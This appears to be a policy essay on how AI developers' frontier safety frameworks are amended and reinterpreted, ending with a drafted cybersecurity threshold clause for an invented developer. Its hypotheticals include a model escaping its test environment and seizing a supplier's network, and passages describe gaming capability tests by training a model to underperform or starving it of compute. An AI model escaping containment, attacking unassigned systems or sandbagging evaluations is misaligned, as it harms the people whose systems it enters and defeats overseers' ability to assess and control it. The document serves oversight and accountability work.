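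To check whether a commitment has changed, readers need the old text. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals the company has completed or changed. But a company can alter its own archive, so outsiders should save copies when a document is published. The Internet Archive does this automatically for many web pages, though it can miss a version that is online only briefly.

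### Trackers and a scoring study

Outside groups can watch many companies at once. The Midas Project's AI Safety Watchtower, for example, tracks changes to AI companies' policies. A tracker can find an unannounced edit quickly, but somebody still has to judge whether the edit weakened the policy.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to make such judgements systematic by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept from each kind of danger. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing decisions.

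Each framework received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see which words each score is based on.

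| Score (%) | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 51 | 47 | 28 | 54 | 75 |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score almost three times the median, so companies could make much stronger promises without inventing new practices. The exception is analysis, where the best practices combined reach only 28%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are the easiest to reinterpret.

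Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and their scores fell on several criteria:

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside teams would test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
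| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | AI research speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rates | It speeds up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

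Google DeepMind's research threshold once had a dated baseline and an example of how much acceleration would count. Version 3.0 also added the option of citing competitors' models to justify a release.

Neither company explained these changes in a changelog, which limited what Stelling and colleagues could conclude. Google DeepMind might have learned that a doubling was the wrong measure, wanted more freedom, or kept the doubling as an internal test and simplified only the public text. The researchers contrasted these unexplained changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, where the company removed its promise to pause but published its reasons at length.

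The scores are rough. The researchers assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good, so a company could score well with thresholds set far too high. They disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Some figures are also inconsistent within the paper. G42's governance score is 38% in the results table and 42% in the discussion, so a fall of a few points between editions would be weak evidence that a company had diluted its commitments.

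Scoring a framework's text cannot reveal a new interpretation of it. When OpenAI explained in February 2026 that its misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, the framework's text stayed the same, so its score would have too.

### Applying the old wording to the current model

An evaluator can check whether an amendment mattered by judging the current model against the old wording. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4, released in between, exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A redline would show that xAI had removed the thresholds, but not that a model already on sale exceeded them. xAI could fairly answer that a draft isn't a promise, but it would still have had to explain why it had proposed those numbers.

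The method works less well if the old test needs data that only the company has. An outsider applying Google DeepMind's former research threshold would have to know how fast the company was improving its models between 2020 and 2024. Like a frozen baseline, an old test also becomes less useful once every new model passes it.

The old-wording test can also miss changes in how people interpret the same words. An evaluator who applies Larkfield's phrase "substantial help" in 2028 may have worked with capable models for years and expect much more of them than the drafters did. To recover the original meaning, the evaluator would need examples that Larkfield had classified when it adopted the phrase.

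### A public log of readings

A company could record those examples in a public log. Each entry would give the date, the disputed words, the relevant facts, the company's reading and its reasons. If Larkfield decided in March that advice on fixing a failed experiment was substantial help, and in November that it wasn't, anyone could compare the two entries.

The US Internal Revenue Service has long done something similar. A taxpayer can ask it how the law applies to a planned transaction, and the agency publishes its answer with identifying details removed. Other taxpayers cannot use the answer as precedent, but they can see whether the agency treated two similar transactions differently.

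Anthropic's page of policy updates is perhaps the closest any AI developer has come to such a log. It includes the company's 2024 admission about its placeholder tasks and both readings of the research threshold in version 3.0, but it mostly covers readings that led to an amendment. A fuller log could usefully include the company's answers to employees' informal questions, without confidential details.

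Outsiders can learn from a log only what the company writes in it. OpenAI made no public determination about the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, so it would have had nothing to enter unless it also had to list undecided cases. Companies may also write vaguer entries once critics start quoting them. Even so, outsiders can ask the company about a specific gap or evasive entry.

### Staff reports and private reports

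Employees may notice a change that never reaches a public document. They attend the meetings where managers decide what a phrase covers, and they know which tests nobody ran. But since July 2026, fewer of Anthropic's staff have been entitled to see all the evidence. The company used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance employees. Under version 3.4, it must share them with at least 200, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

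Two hundred readers are still enough to make a misleading public report risky. But the reporting procedure covers noncompliance, and a new interpretation may not look like noncompliance, especially to someone who joined after the old one was last used. The public also may not hear of a valid complaint. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Other companies promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on protecting employees who speak up. Anthropic got 90%, and eight companies got 10% or less.

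An outside reviewer can compare a company's private report with the public one. METR did this and found that Anthropic's public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" rested partly on an indicator of 1.97. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its published review.

But the two versions can match and still leave out important evidence. When METR examined Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, there were no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Comparing the versions also won't reveal a lenient reading that the company uses in both.

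A reviewer may also be unable to disclose what the difference is. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see how much they were missing, but they still had to trust METR's account of what the redacted evidence meant.

### Panels of readers

A reader panel measures interpretation more directly. An organiser writes short descriptions of invented models and asks people outside the company whether each one crosses the threshold. The readers see the commitment's text but not the company's answers, and they decide separately so that one confident person cannot sway the rest. The company then classifies the same models.

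The idea has a precedent in contract law. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (2017), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed that courts settle disputes over wording by surveying a large representative sample and adopting the majority's reading. They tried the method on five real cases. Courts already accept surveys in trademark disputes, where the question is often whether shoppers would confuse two brands.

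A survey is useful partly because people misjudge how others will read a text. Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson reported in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008) that judges and laypeople both overestimated how many people shared their reading of a contract. A company's safety officer may likewise sincerely think that the company's interpretation is the obvious one.

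A survey's organiser can influence the answers through the wording of the questions, or run several versions and publish only the one with the most convenient result. A 52% majority is better evidence that a term is unclear than of what it means. The organiser should therefore publish the questions before collecting answers, and report how divided the readers were.

The choice of readers matters more for a safety framework than for a consumer contract. A member of the public may not know what makes a computer system "hardened", so a panel interpreting OpenAI's Critical threshold would need security specialists. But specialists often work for AI companies or hope to, and may share the industry's assumptions. A panel could include specialists without such ties and educated outsiders, and report the two groups' answers separately. If only the specialists agreed with the company's interpretation,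 the term might have a technical meaning that the company should publish.

### Language models as readers

Surveying people is slow and expensive. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed a cheaper approach, asking large language models what a contract means. They used models to estimate the ordinary meaning of disputed terms in contracts from well-known cases, measure how ambiguous the terms were, and judge how much outside evidence should change the answer. In one case, the question was whether "flood" in an insurance policy included water from the levees that failed in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

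To detect drift, an organiser can keep a copy of an openly available language model and ask it the same questions years later. The stored model stays the same, an advantage that Arbel and Hoffman's courts would not need, whereas a human reader's expectations change as AI improves.

Later tests give reasons for caution. Jonathan Choi found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that models' interpretations depended heavily on how he phrased the question, how he processed the output and which model he used. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's answer, and that the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with those of people.

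Those experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may be more consistent. An organiser can check by asking each question in several formats and comparing the answers with a human panel's. Even a perfectly consistent model may have been trained on articles about the dispute it is supposed to judge, and its developer may be the company whose promise is in question. Language models are therefore better suited to searching hundreds of scenarios for likely disagreements, which people can then examine.

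### Twenty scenarios

Suppose an organiser writes 20 scenarios about Larkfield's phrase "substantial help". In one, a model explains why a student's cell culture died. In another, it plans an entire experiment but gets one step wrong. The panel's answer to each scenario is its majority view:

| | Panel: crossed | Panel: not crossed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Larkfield: crossed | 6 | 1 | 7 |
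| Larkfield: not crossed | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Larkfield and the panel agree on 6 + 8 = 14 scenarios, or 70%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Larkfield answers "crossed" 35% of the time and the panel 55%. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer "crossed" in 0.35 × 0.55 = 19.25% of scenarios and "not crossed" in 0.65 × 0.45 = 29.25%, so they would agree in 48.5%.

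Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

(0.70 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Larkfield and the panel are far from a shared reading, but kappa does not show who benefits from their disagreements. If the six disagreements had split three and three, kappa would have been 0.39, almost the same.

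In five of the six disagreements, Larkfield's reading would let it avoid adding safeguards that the panel thinks it owes. A sign test gives the chance of at least five out of six favouring the company if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, which is (6 + 1) / 64, or about 0.11. This is above the 0.05 threshold that researchers often use, so the sample suggests that Larkfield's reading has drifted in its own favour but doesn't establish it.

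More scenarios would help. With 40 scenarios and the same proportions, ten of twelve disagreements would favour Larkfield, and the probability would fall to about 0.02. But the new scenarios would have to differ in substance, because five versions of the dead cell culture would mostly count the same disagreement five times.

Even a very low probability would not prove drift. Larkfield may have read "substantial help" narrowly from the day it published the clause. To find out, the organiser needs to run the panel when the company adopts the threshold and again later with the same scenarios. The number that each side calls "crossed" could then change in several ways:

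| At adoption | Two years later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield 7, panel 11 | Larkfield 7, panel 11 | They disagreed from the start |
| Larkfield 11, panel 11 | Larkfield 7, panel 11 | Larkfield's reading has narrowed |
| Larkfield 11, panel 11 | Larkfield 7, panel 7 | Everyone's reading has narrowed |

The organiser should also compare the answers scenario by scenario, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. The organiser should bring back some of the original readers, to see whether individuals have changed their minds, and add some new readers, in case the returning ones remember their old answers.

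If everyone now reads "substantial help" more narrowly, Larkfield may have done nothing wrong. People who use powerful models every day may stop thinking of laboratory advice as substantial help. But the original answers are the better guide to what Larkfield promised, because the advice is as useful to someone making a virus as it was two years earlier.

Larkfield could try to look consistent by answering invented cases strictly while reading the clause leniently for its own models. The organiser can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret until the second round and basing others on models that Larkfield has already assessed, with identifying details removed. If Larkfield calls the disguised model "crossed" after clearing the real one, it will have to explain the difference.

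## A threshold clause drafted from these cases

Since 2023, developers have rewritten thresholds, reread them and left them unapplied. No single drafting device would have dealt with every case.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | How the change became public | Drafting device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's autonomy tasks, 2023–24 | Staff replaced the listed tests without amending the policy | Anthropic, in a compliance review | A later policy update | A rule on who may replace a test |
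| Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | Security no longer had to stop employees with access to model weights | Anthropic announced it | Changelog and redline, eight days before a release | Notice, and old terms for models already under test |
| Google DeepMind's research threshold, September 2025 | The example of "2x" and its 2020–2024 baseline disappeared | Stelling and colleagues | New text without an explanation | A dated baseline, and reasons for each change |
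| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The reading of a safeguards requirement | OpenAI, then the Midas Project | A note on the day of release | The more protective reading until an amendment, and an outside decider |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause disappeared | Anthropic announced it | Detailed public reasons | A list of abandoned duties |
| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | "Significantly help" became "functionally substitute" | Outside readers | Redline, with a short description | Results under both wordings |
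| OpenAI's research model, July 2026 | Nothing, because OpenAI published no decision | Outside experts | OpenAI did not address it | A deadline and a presumption |
| Anthropic's automated research, August to November 2026 | "Not yet" became "met", because of forecasts | METR questioned the August finding | A securities filing | A stated level of confidence, and outside review |
| ABM Treaty, 1985 | The government's reading of the same text | Senators | A television interview | Explanations published at adoption |

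OpenAI's cybersecurity row was ambiguous, so somebody had to choose between two meanings. The words "many" and "hardened" in its Critical definition are vague, so they need evidence and a cut-off. Anthropic made its amendments openly, so critics needed a chance to object before the changes took effect more than they needed clearer definitions. OpenAI published no decision on the research model, and only a deadline with a consequence for missing it would have produced one.

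The devices also depend on one another. With only a deadline, for example, a company could answer on time using whichever reading suited it.

### The commitment

Larkfield, the invented developer, could combine these devices in one commitment on cybersecurity. It begins with the purpose, the threshold and the definitions:

> (1) Purpose. Larkfield makes this commitment so that none of its models breaks into well-defended computer systems, or helps anyone else do so, before Larkfield has working safeguards against it. (2) Threshold. A model meets the threshold if it can take control of a well-defended network without human help. It meets the threshold automatically if it takes control of the test network at least once in 60 attempts. A model that fails all 60 still meets the threshold if other evidence makes it more likely than not that it has the ability. (3) Definitions. "Model" includes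 unreleased versions and several models working together. The "test network" is the copy of a company's network in Appendix A, with the defences that the appendix listed on 1 January 2027. A network is "well-defended" if it has those defences. "Without human help" means that nobody helps after setting the goal and supplying the tools. Other companies' models do not affect whether a model meets the threshold.

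The 60-attempt test is a rule backed by a broader standard. Other evidence can put a model over the threshold even if it fails the test, but cannot exempt a model that passes. The definitions settle questions that arose over OpenAI's research model, such as whether two models working together count. The date stops Larkfield from making the test harder to pass by adding new defences every year.

Anterola and colleagues propose a similar trigger for the whole industry. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The developer would fix the number of attempts in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But under their formula, a single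 success is always enough to meet this requirement. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%.

Missing a dangerous model is the greater worry, and with only ten attempts this could easily happen. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of failing all ten, compared with about a 5% chance of failing all 60 of Larkfield's attempts.

The next paragraphs cover what Larkfield must do, and when:

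> 4\. Decision. Larkfield will test a model before anyone outside its training team uses it, and each time the effective compute used in training doubles. A review also starts if the model escapes its test environment, if it attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, or if the Panel finds that an outsider has credible evidence. Within 14 days of the first scored attempt or the event, the head of safety will publish a decision and the reasons for it, including the reading of any disputed words.
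>
> 5\. Presumption. Until the head of safety publishes the decision, Larkfield will not release the model or connect it to the internet. If the head of safety misses the deadline or cannot tell whether the model meets the threshold, Larkfield will treat it as meeting the threshold.
>
> 6\. Response. Within 24 hours of a decision that a model meets the threshold, Larkfield will stop training and running it, except on computers with no internet connection. It will not release or reconnect the model until an independent security firm has confirmed that the safeguards in Appendix B are in place and has failed to defeat them in 1,000 hours of trying. Larkfield will publish the firm's report, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

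OpenAI's instruction to halt development applies only until the company has "specified" safeguards. Larkfield has to show that its safeguards work, and anyone can check whether it has published the firm's report. The head of safety can limit the burden of the presumption by deciding on the day of the test.

The remaining paragraphs are about disputes and changes:

> 7\. Ambiguity. If any words here have more than one reasonable meaning, Larkfield will follow the meaning that better serves the purpose in paragraph 1 until the Panel rules or an amendment takes effect.
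>
> 8\. Outside decider. The Alder Panel decides what these words mean. The Alder Institute appoints its three members, who may not have a financial interest in any AI developer. Anyone may send the Panel a question. If any member thinks it serious, the Panel will publish an answer within ten business days, and Larkfield will follow it. The Institute may ask a court to enforce this commitment.
>
> 9\. Amendment. The board may amend this commitment. Larkfield will publish its reasons, a redline and a list of every duty that the amendment removes or relaxes. A change that relaxes anything takes effect after 30 days and never applies to a model that Larkfield has already begun to test. For 12 months after any change, Larkfield will publish each new model's result under both wordings. If the Panel agrees that the test network is faulty, Larkfield may replace the network as soon as it has published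 the old result.
>
> 10\. Emergency. If an attack that endangers lives is under way, Larkfield may give named defenders access to a model despite paragraphs 5 and 6. A competitor's progress is not an emergency. Access ends after 48 hours unless the Panel approves it, and after 14 days in any case. Larkfield will publish an account within seven days after access ends.

The Alder Institute is an invented nonprofit. An internal group would know Larkfield's models better, but the company could reorganise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

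The Panel rules only on meaning, so Larkfield still weighs the evidence. A biased head of safety could decide that troubling evidence falls just short of "more likely than not". Outsiders could read the published reasons and criticise that judgement, but they could not overrule it.

The last sentence of paragraph 10 is there because companies can later broaden their emergency exceptions. GovAI notes that Anthropic did this in version 2.0, extending its exception to cases where competitors lack equivalent safeguards.

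### METR's example framework

METR's template for developers is much longer and covers four kinds of risk. Its cybersecurity threshold is AI that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire experts. The developer treats a model as having reached this threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of users who want advanced hacking help, watch for misuse and make a "best-effort" attempt to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

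METR's version is better at anticipating danger because the developer has to forecast when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far, with early, middle and late estimates, and justify each one. METR's version is also stricter about testing. Evaluators must keep running a model until its performance levels off or the cost matches a skilled person's fee, and the developer must tell them whether it has tuned the model to their tests. Larkfield's appendix should include these requirements.

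But METR sets no deadline for deciding whether a model has reached a level, assigns nobody to settle disputed wording, and requires no notice before looser terms take effect. An outsider would also struggle to show that a developer had not made its best effort. METR warns that the listed safeguards may be insufficient and that the template isn't necessarily its ideal.

Its changelog is a good example of what paragraph 9 requires. For the August 2025 version, METR listed what it had taken out or weakened, including "Removed red-teaming" and "Reduced public transparency requirements", although it put these items near the end, under "Various other changes".

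### Two models under the clause

Suppose Larkfield begins testing a model called Kestrel on 1 March 2027, and Kestrel fails all 60 attempts. On 5 March, during a different test, it escapes and takes control of a supplier's network. Larkfield has to keep Kestrel offline and publish a decision by 19 March.

The head of safety first argues that Kestrel had human help because an engineer gave it a scanning program, but the definition rules this out. A better argument is that the network may not have had the listed defences, because one of the supplier's 400 computers lacked a security update. "Has those defences" could mean that every computer has them or that the network as a whole does. Larkfield asks the Panel on 8 March. The answer may not arrive until 22 March, so Larkfield must use the more protective reading in the meantime. On 19 March, it announces that Kestrel meets the threshold.

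Meanwhile, the board publishes an amendment on 10 March requiring the defences on every computer. The amendment takes effect on 9 April but never applies to Kestrel, because the tests began earlier. Larkfield releases the model only after the security firm has tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. The clause works here even though Kestrel passed no test and the head of safety had a plausible excuse.

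Suppose Larkfield tests Heron, a model that repairs software, on 13 September. On its 41st attempt, Heron takes control of the test network because a technician left an administrator's password in a text file. Nobody thinks Heron could have got in without the password, but Heron automatically meets the threshold. The Panel agrees on 27 September that the test was faulty, and Larkfield needs another week to run a new one.

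A group of hospitals needed Heron to fix a flaw in its records software, but the clause blocked the request because no attack was under way and the emergency exception did not apply. On 29 September, criminals exploited the flaw with another company's model, and the hospitals cancelled two days of operations. Heron then failed all 60 attempts on the repaired network, so withholding it had protected nobody.

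Such delays may be especially harmful now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a possibly temporary advantage over attackers. Extending the exception to attacks that have not yet happened could exempt every release, because almost any capable model might prevent some future attack. Larkfield would do better to let the Panel approve supervised use by named defenders while it examines a suspect test, though even that would take a few days.

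### Honouring a threshold that seems not to count

Larkfield's staff would have been tempted to ignore Heron's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a case "should not count", because companies rushing to release a model will find rationalisations. But Mowshowitz thinks that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a leading developer would probably change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. If a model was plainly dangerous but had not technically crossed the threshold, the developer would probably act as if it had. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far, but outsiders are relying on the companies' judgement and not on their thresholds.

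Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how good the test is and how well staff can spot false alarms. Suppose ten of Larkfield's models pass the test over several years, six of them are harmless, and keeping a harmless model offline costs $20 million. Keeping all ten offline would waste $120 million. Staff with the power to waive the threshold could save that money, but they might also waive it for a dangerous model and cause $1 billion in harm. Waivers are then worthwhile only if staff make fewer than 0.12 such mistakes, on average, across the four dangerous models. They would have to recognise more than 97% of dangerous models while their colleagues were waiting to release them.

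If the test were so much worse that 99 of every 100 alarms were false, honouring them all would cost $1.98 billion and prevent at most $1 billion in harm. Larkfield should then replace the test.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones. But the bar for loosening them should be much higher than it is now, especially when the change responds to a pending event, and companies should accept some real disadvantages even when a rule has come to look foolish. Paragraph 9 follows this approach. Larkfield may abandon a bad threshold for its next model, but must keep it for the current one unless the Panel agrees that the test itself is broken.

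### Whether strict reading leads companies to promise less

The strongest evidence that it does comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening is bad.

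Karnofsky also described how an overly ambitious promise affected Anthropic. Its leaders thought that within two years its models might well cross thresholds that seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without drastically slowing development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. By contrast, the goal of making models resist jailbreaks was ambitious but achievable, and it got busy teams across the company to cooperate.

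This is a good argument for promising only what a company can do, but a weaker one for vague wording. Karnofsky's own account includes an example of a problem caused by vague wording. Some staff believed that level 3 security had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to model weights, while others thought it did not. He considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available and believed that the company probably met the looser one even without one of its main security projects. With a clear definition, staff could have debated the requirement before starting the work.

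Suppose Larkfield has a 25% chance of keeping an ambitious promise that would prevent 80% of a certain harm, and a 90% chance of keeping a modest one that would prevent 40%. On average, the ambitious promise prevents 20% of the harm and the modest one 36%. People can also plan around the modest promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause, although Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen.

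An ambitious goal can still be useful if a company doesn't present it as a promise. Anthropic now has a safety roadmap whose targets it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Larkfield could likewise publish a short list of commitments that it expects outsiders to read strictly, along with a longer list of nonbinding goals.

Critics told Karnofsky that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment. He answered that the change had taken about a year of effort, so "anytime" was inaccurate. But outsiders could not see that effort, and it would not have stopped a company that cared less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right, because public anger was the enforcement mechanism. If critics had to judge every change only on its merits, as Karnofsky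 would like, the promise would add little to the company's current opinion of what it should do.

Strict reading therefore probably does deter companies from making some promises. Larkfield's clause limits the effect by letting the company out of its commitment if it waits thirty days and explains itself publicly. A company that promises nothing still faces none of these requirements. Legislators could correct that by requiring a minimum commitment from every company, but Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 does not.

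### Liability and vague wording

SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a state can more easily prove that a company missed a 14-day deadline than that its argument was not "strong". The fine is a minor part of that reason, since the maximum per violation is only 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest company the main duties cover. Lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI could cost far more.

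A company might respond by keeping its exact promises out of the document it is legally required to follow. Anthropic's policy is "not designed to be comprehensive", and Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond it. This is reasonable, since a policy that listed every legal duty would be hard to read. But a less careful developer could publish a strict voluntary policy for the public and a loose framework for the state. Larkfield should therefore declare that its cybersecurity commitment is part of its legal framework.

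Paragraph 7 removes some of Larkfield's benefit from ambiguity, because Larkfield has to follow the more protective meaning, but it does little about vagueness. Legislators could help by protecting a developer from penalties if it followed a published ruling from an independent panel. Exact wording would then reduce the developer's legal risk, since it would make a ruling easier to get and to follow.

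### Tests that expire or invite gaming

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, felt something like grief for the first version of the policy, which had crisp thresholds and concrete safeguards. But he thought version 3.0 was better, because it had proved extremely hard to specify such thresholds sensibly years in advance.

Recent cybersecurity tests support him. On the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues would use as a trigger, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025. Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. No model met the threshold at the end of 2025, but at least two would have met it by the following spring. This is how a threshold should work, but once models cross it, it no longer distinguishes among stronger ones. Larkfield's clause has the same limit, so the company would need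 to write a second, higher threshold before its models crossed the first.

Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, worried that dropping fixed thresholds altogether could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

A developer can also game a fixed test. Larkfield could train Kestrel to do badly on that network, give it poor tools or stop each attempt early. Karnofsky warned that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may try to comply with its wording while ignoring its purpose. Limiting computing power is an easy way to do this. Anterola and colleagues report that success on the 32-step attack kept rising as models used more tokens, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with Larkfield's budget might succeed if a criminal gang gave it a larger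 one.

The standard in paragraph 2 is the main protection, because evidence from a larger budget or a different network also counts. The appendix should set a budget that rises as computing gets cheaper, and Larkfield should disclose any training on similar tasks. These measures make gaming harder to hide, but a company determined to pass could still choose what its staff look for.

### Rivals that promise nothing

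Anthropic justified version 3.0 partly by citing the danger of pausing alone. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought a company would probably lose the ability to rule out danger long before it could convince others that the danger was real. If it paused in between, it might look alarmist and have less influence later.

This objection applies less to Larkfield's clause than to a promise to stop all development, because the clause takes one model offline and lets other research continue. But if Marlow, an invented competitor of Larkfield's, released an equally capable model without safeguards, Larkfield would still lose customers, and criminals would use Marlow's model instead.

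Larkfield could then amend the clause, with thirty days' notice, and give Marlow's release as the reason. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, would have required more candour. A company that continued because of its rivals would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language, because he thinks a company may be unable to show whether the risk is high or low. Larkfield could adapt the idea by stating which safeguards it had dropped, what its security firm had found and what it did not know.

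If Larkfield knows that it would not hold back alone, it should state that condition in the text from the start. Mowshowitz made the same point about Anthropic, whose earlier policy had treated competition more as an emergency than as a condition of the whole promise. A clause that applied only while named competitors kept similar safeguards would protect the public less than an unconditional one, but employees, customers and regulators would know what they could rely on.
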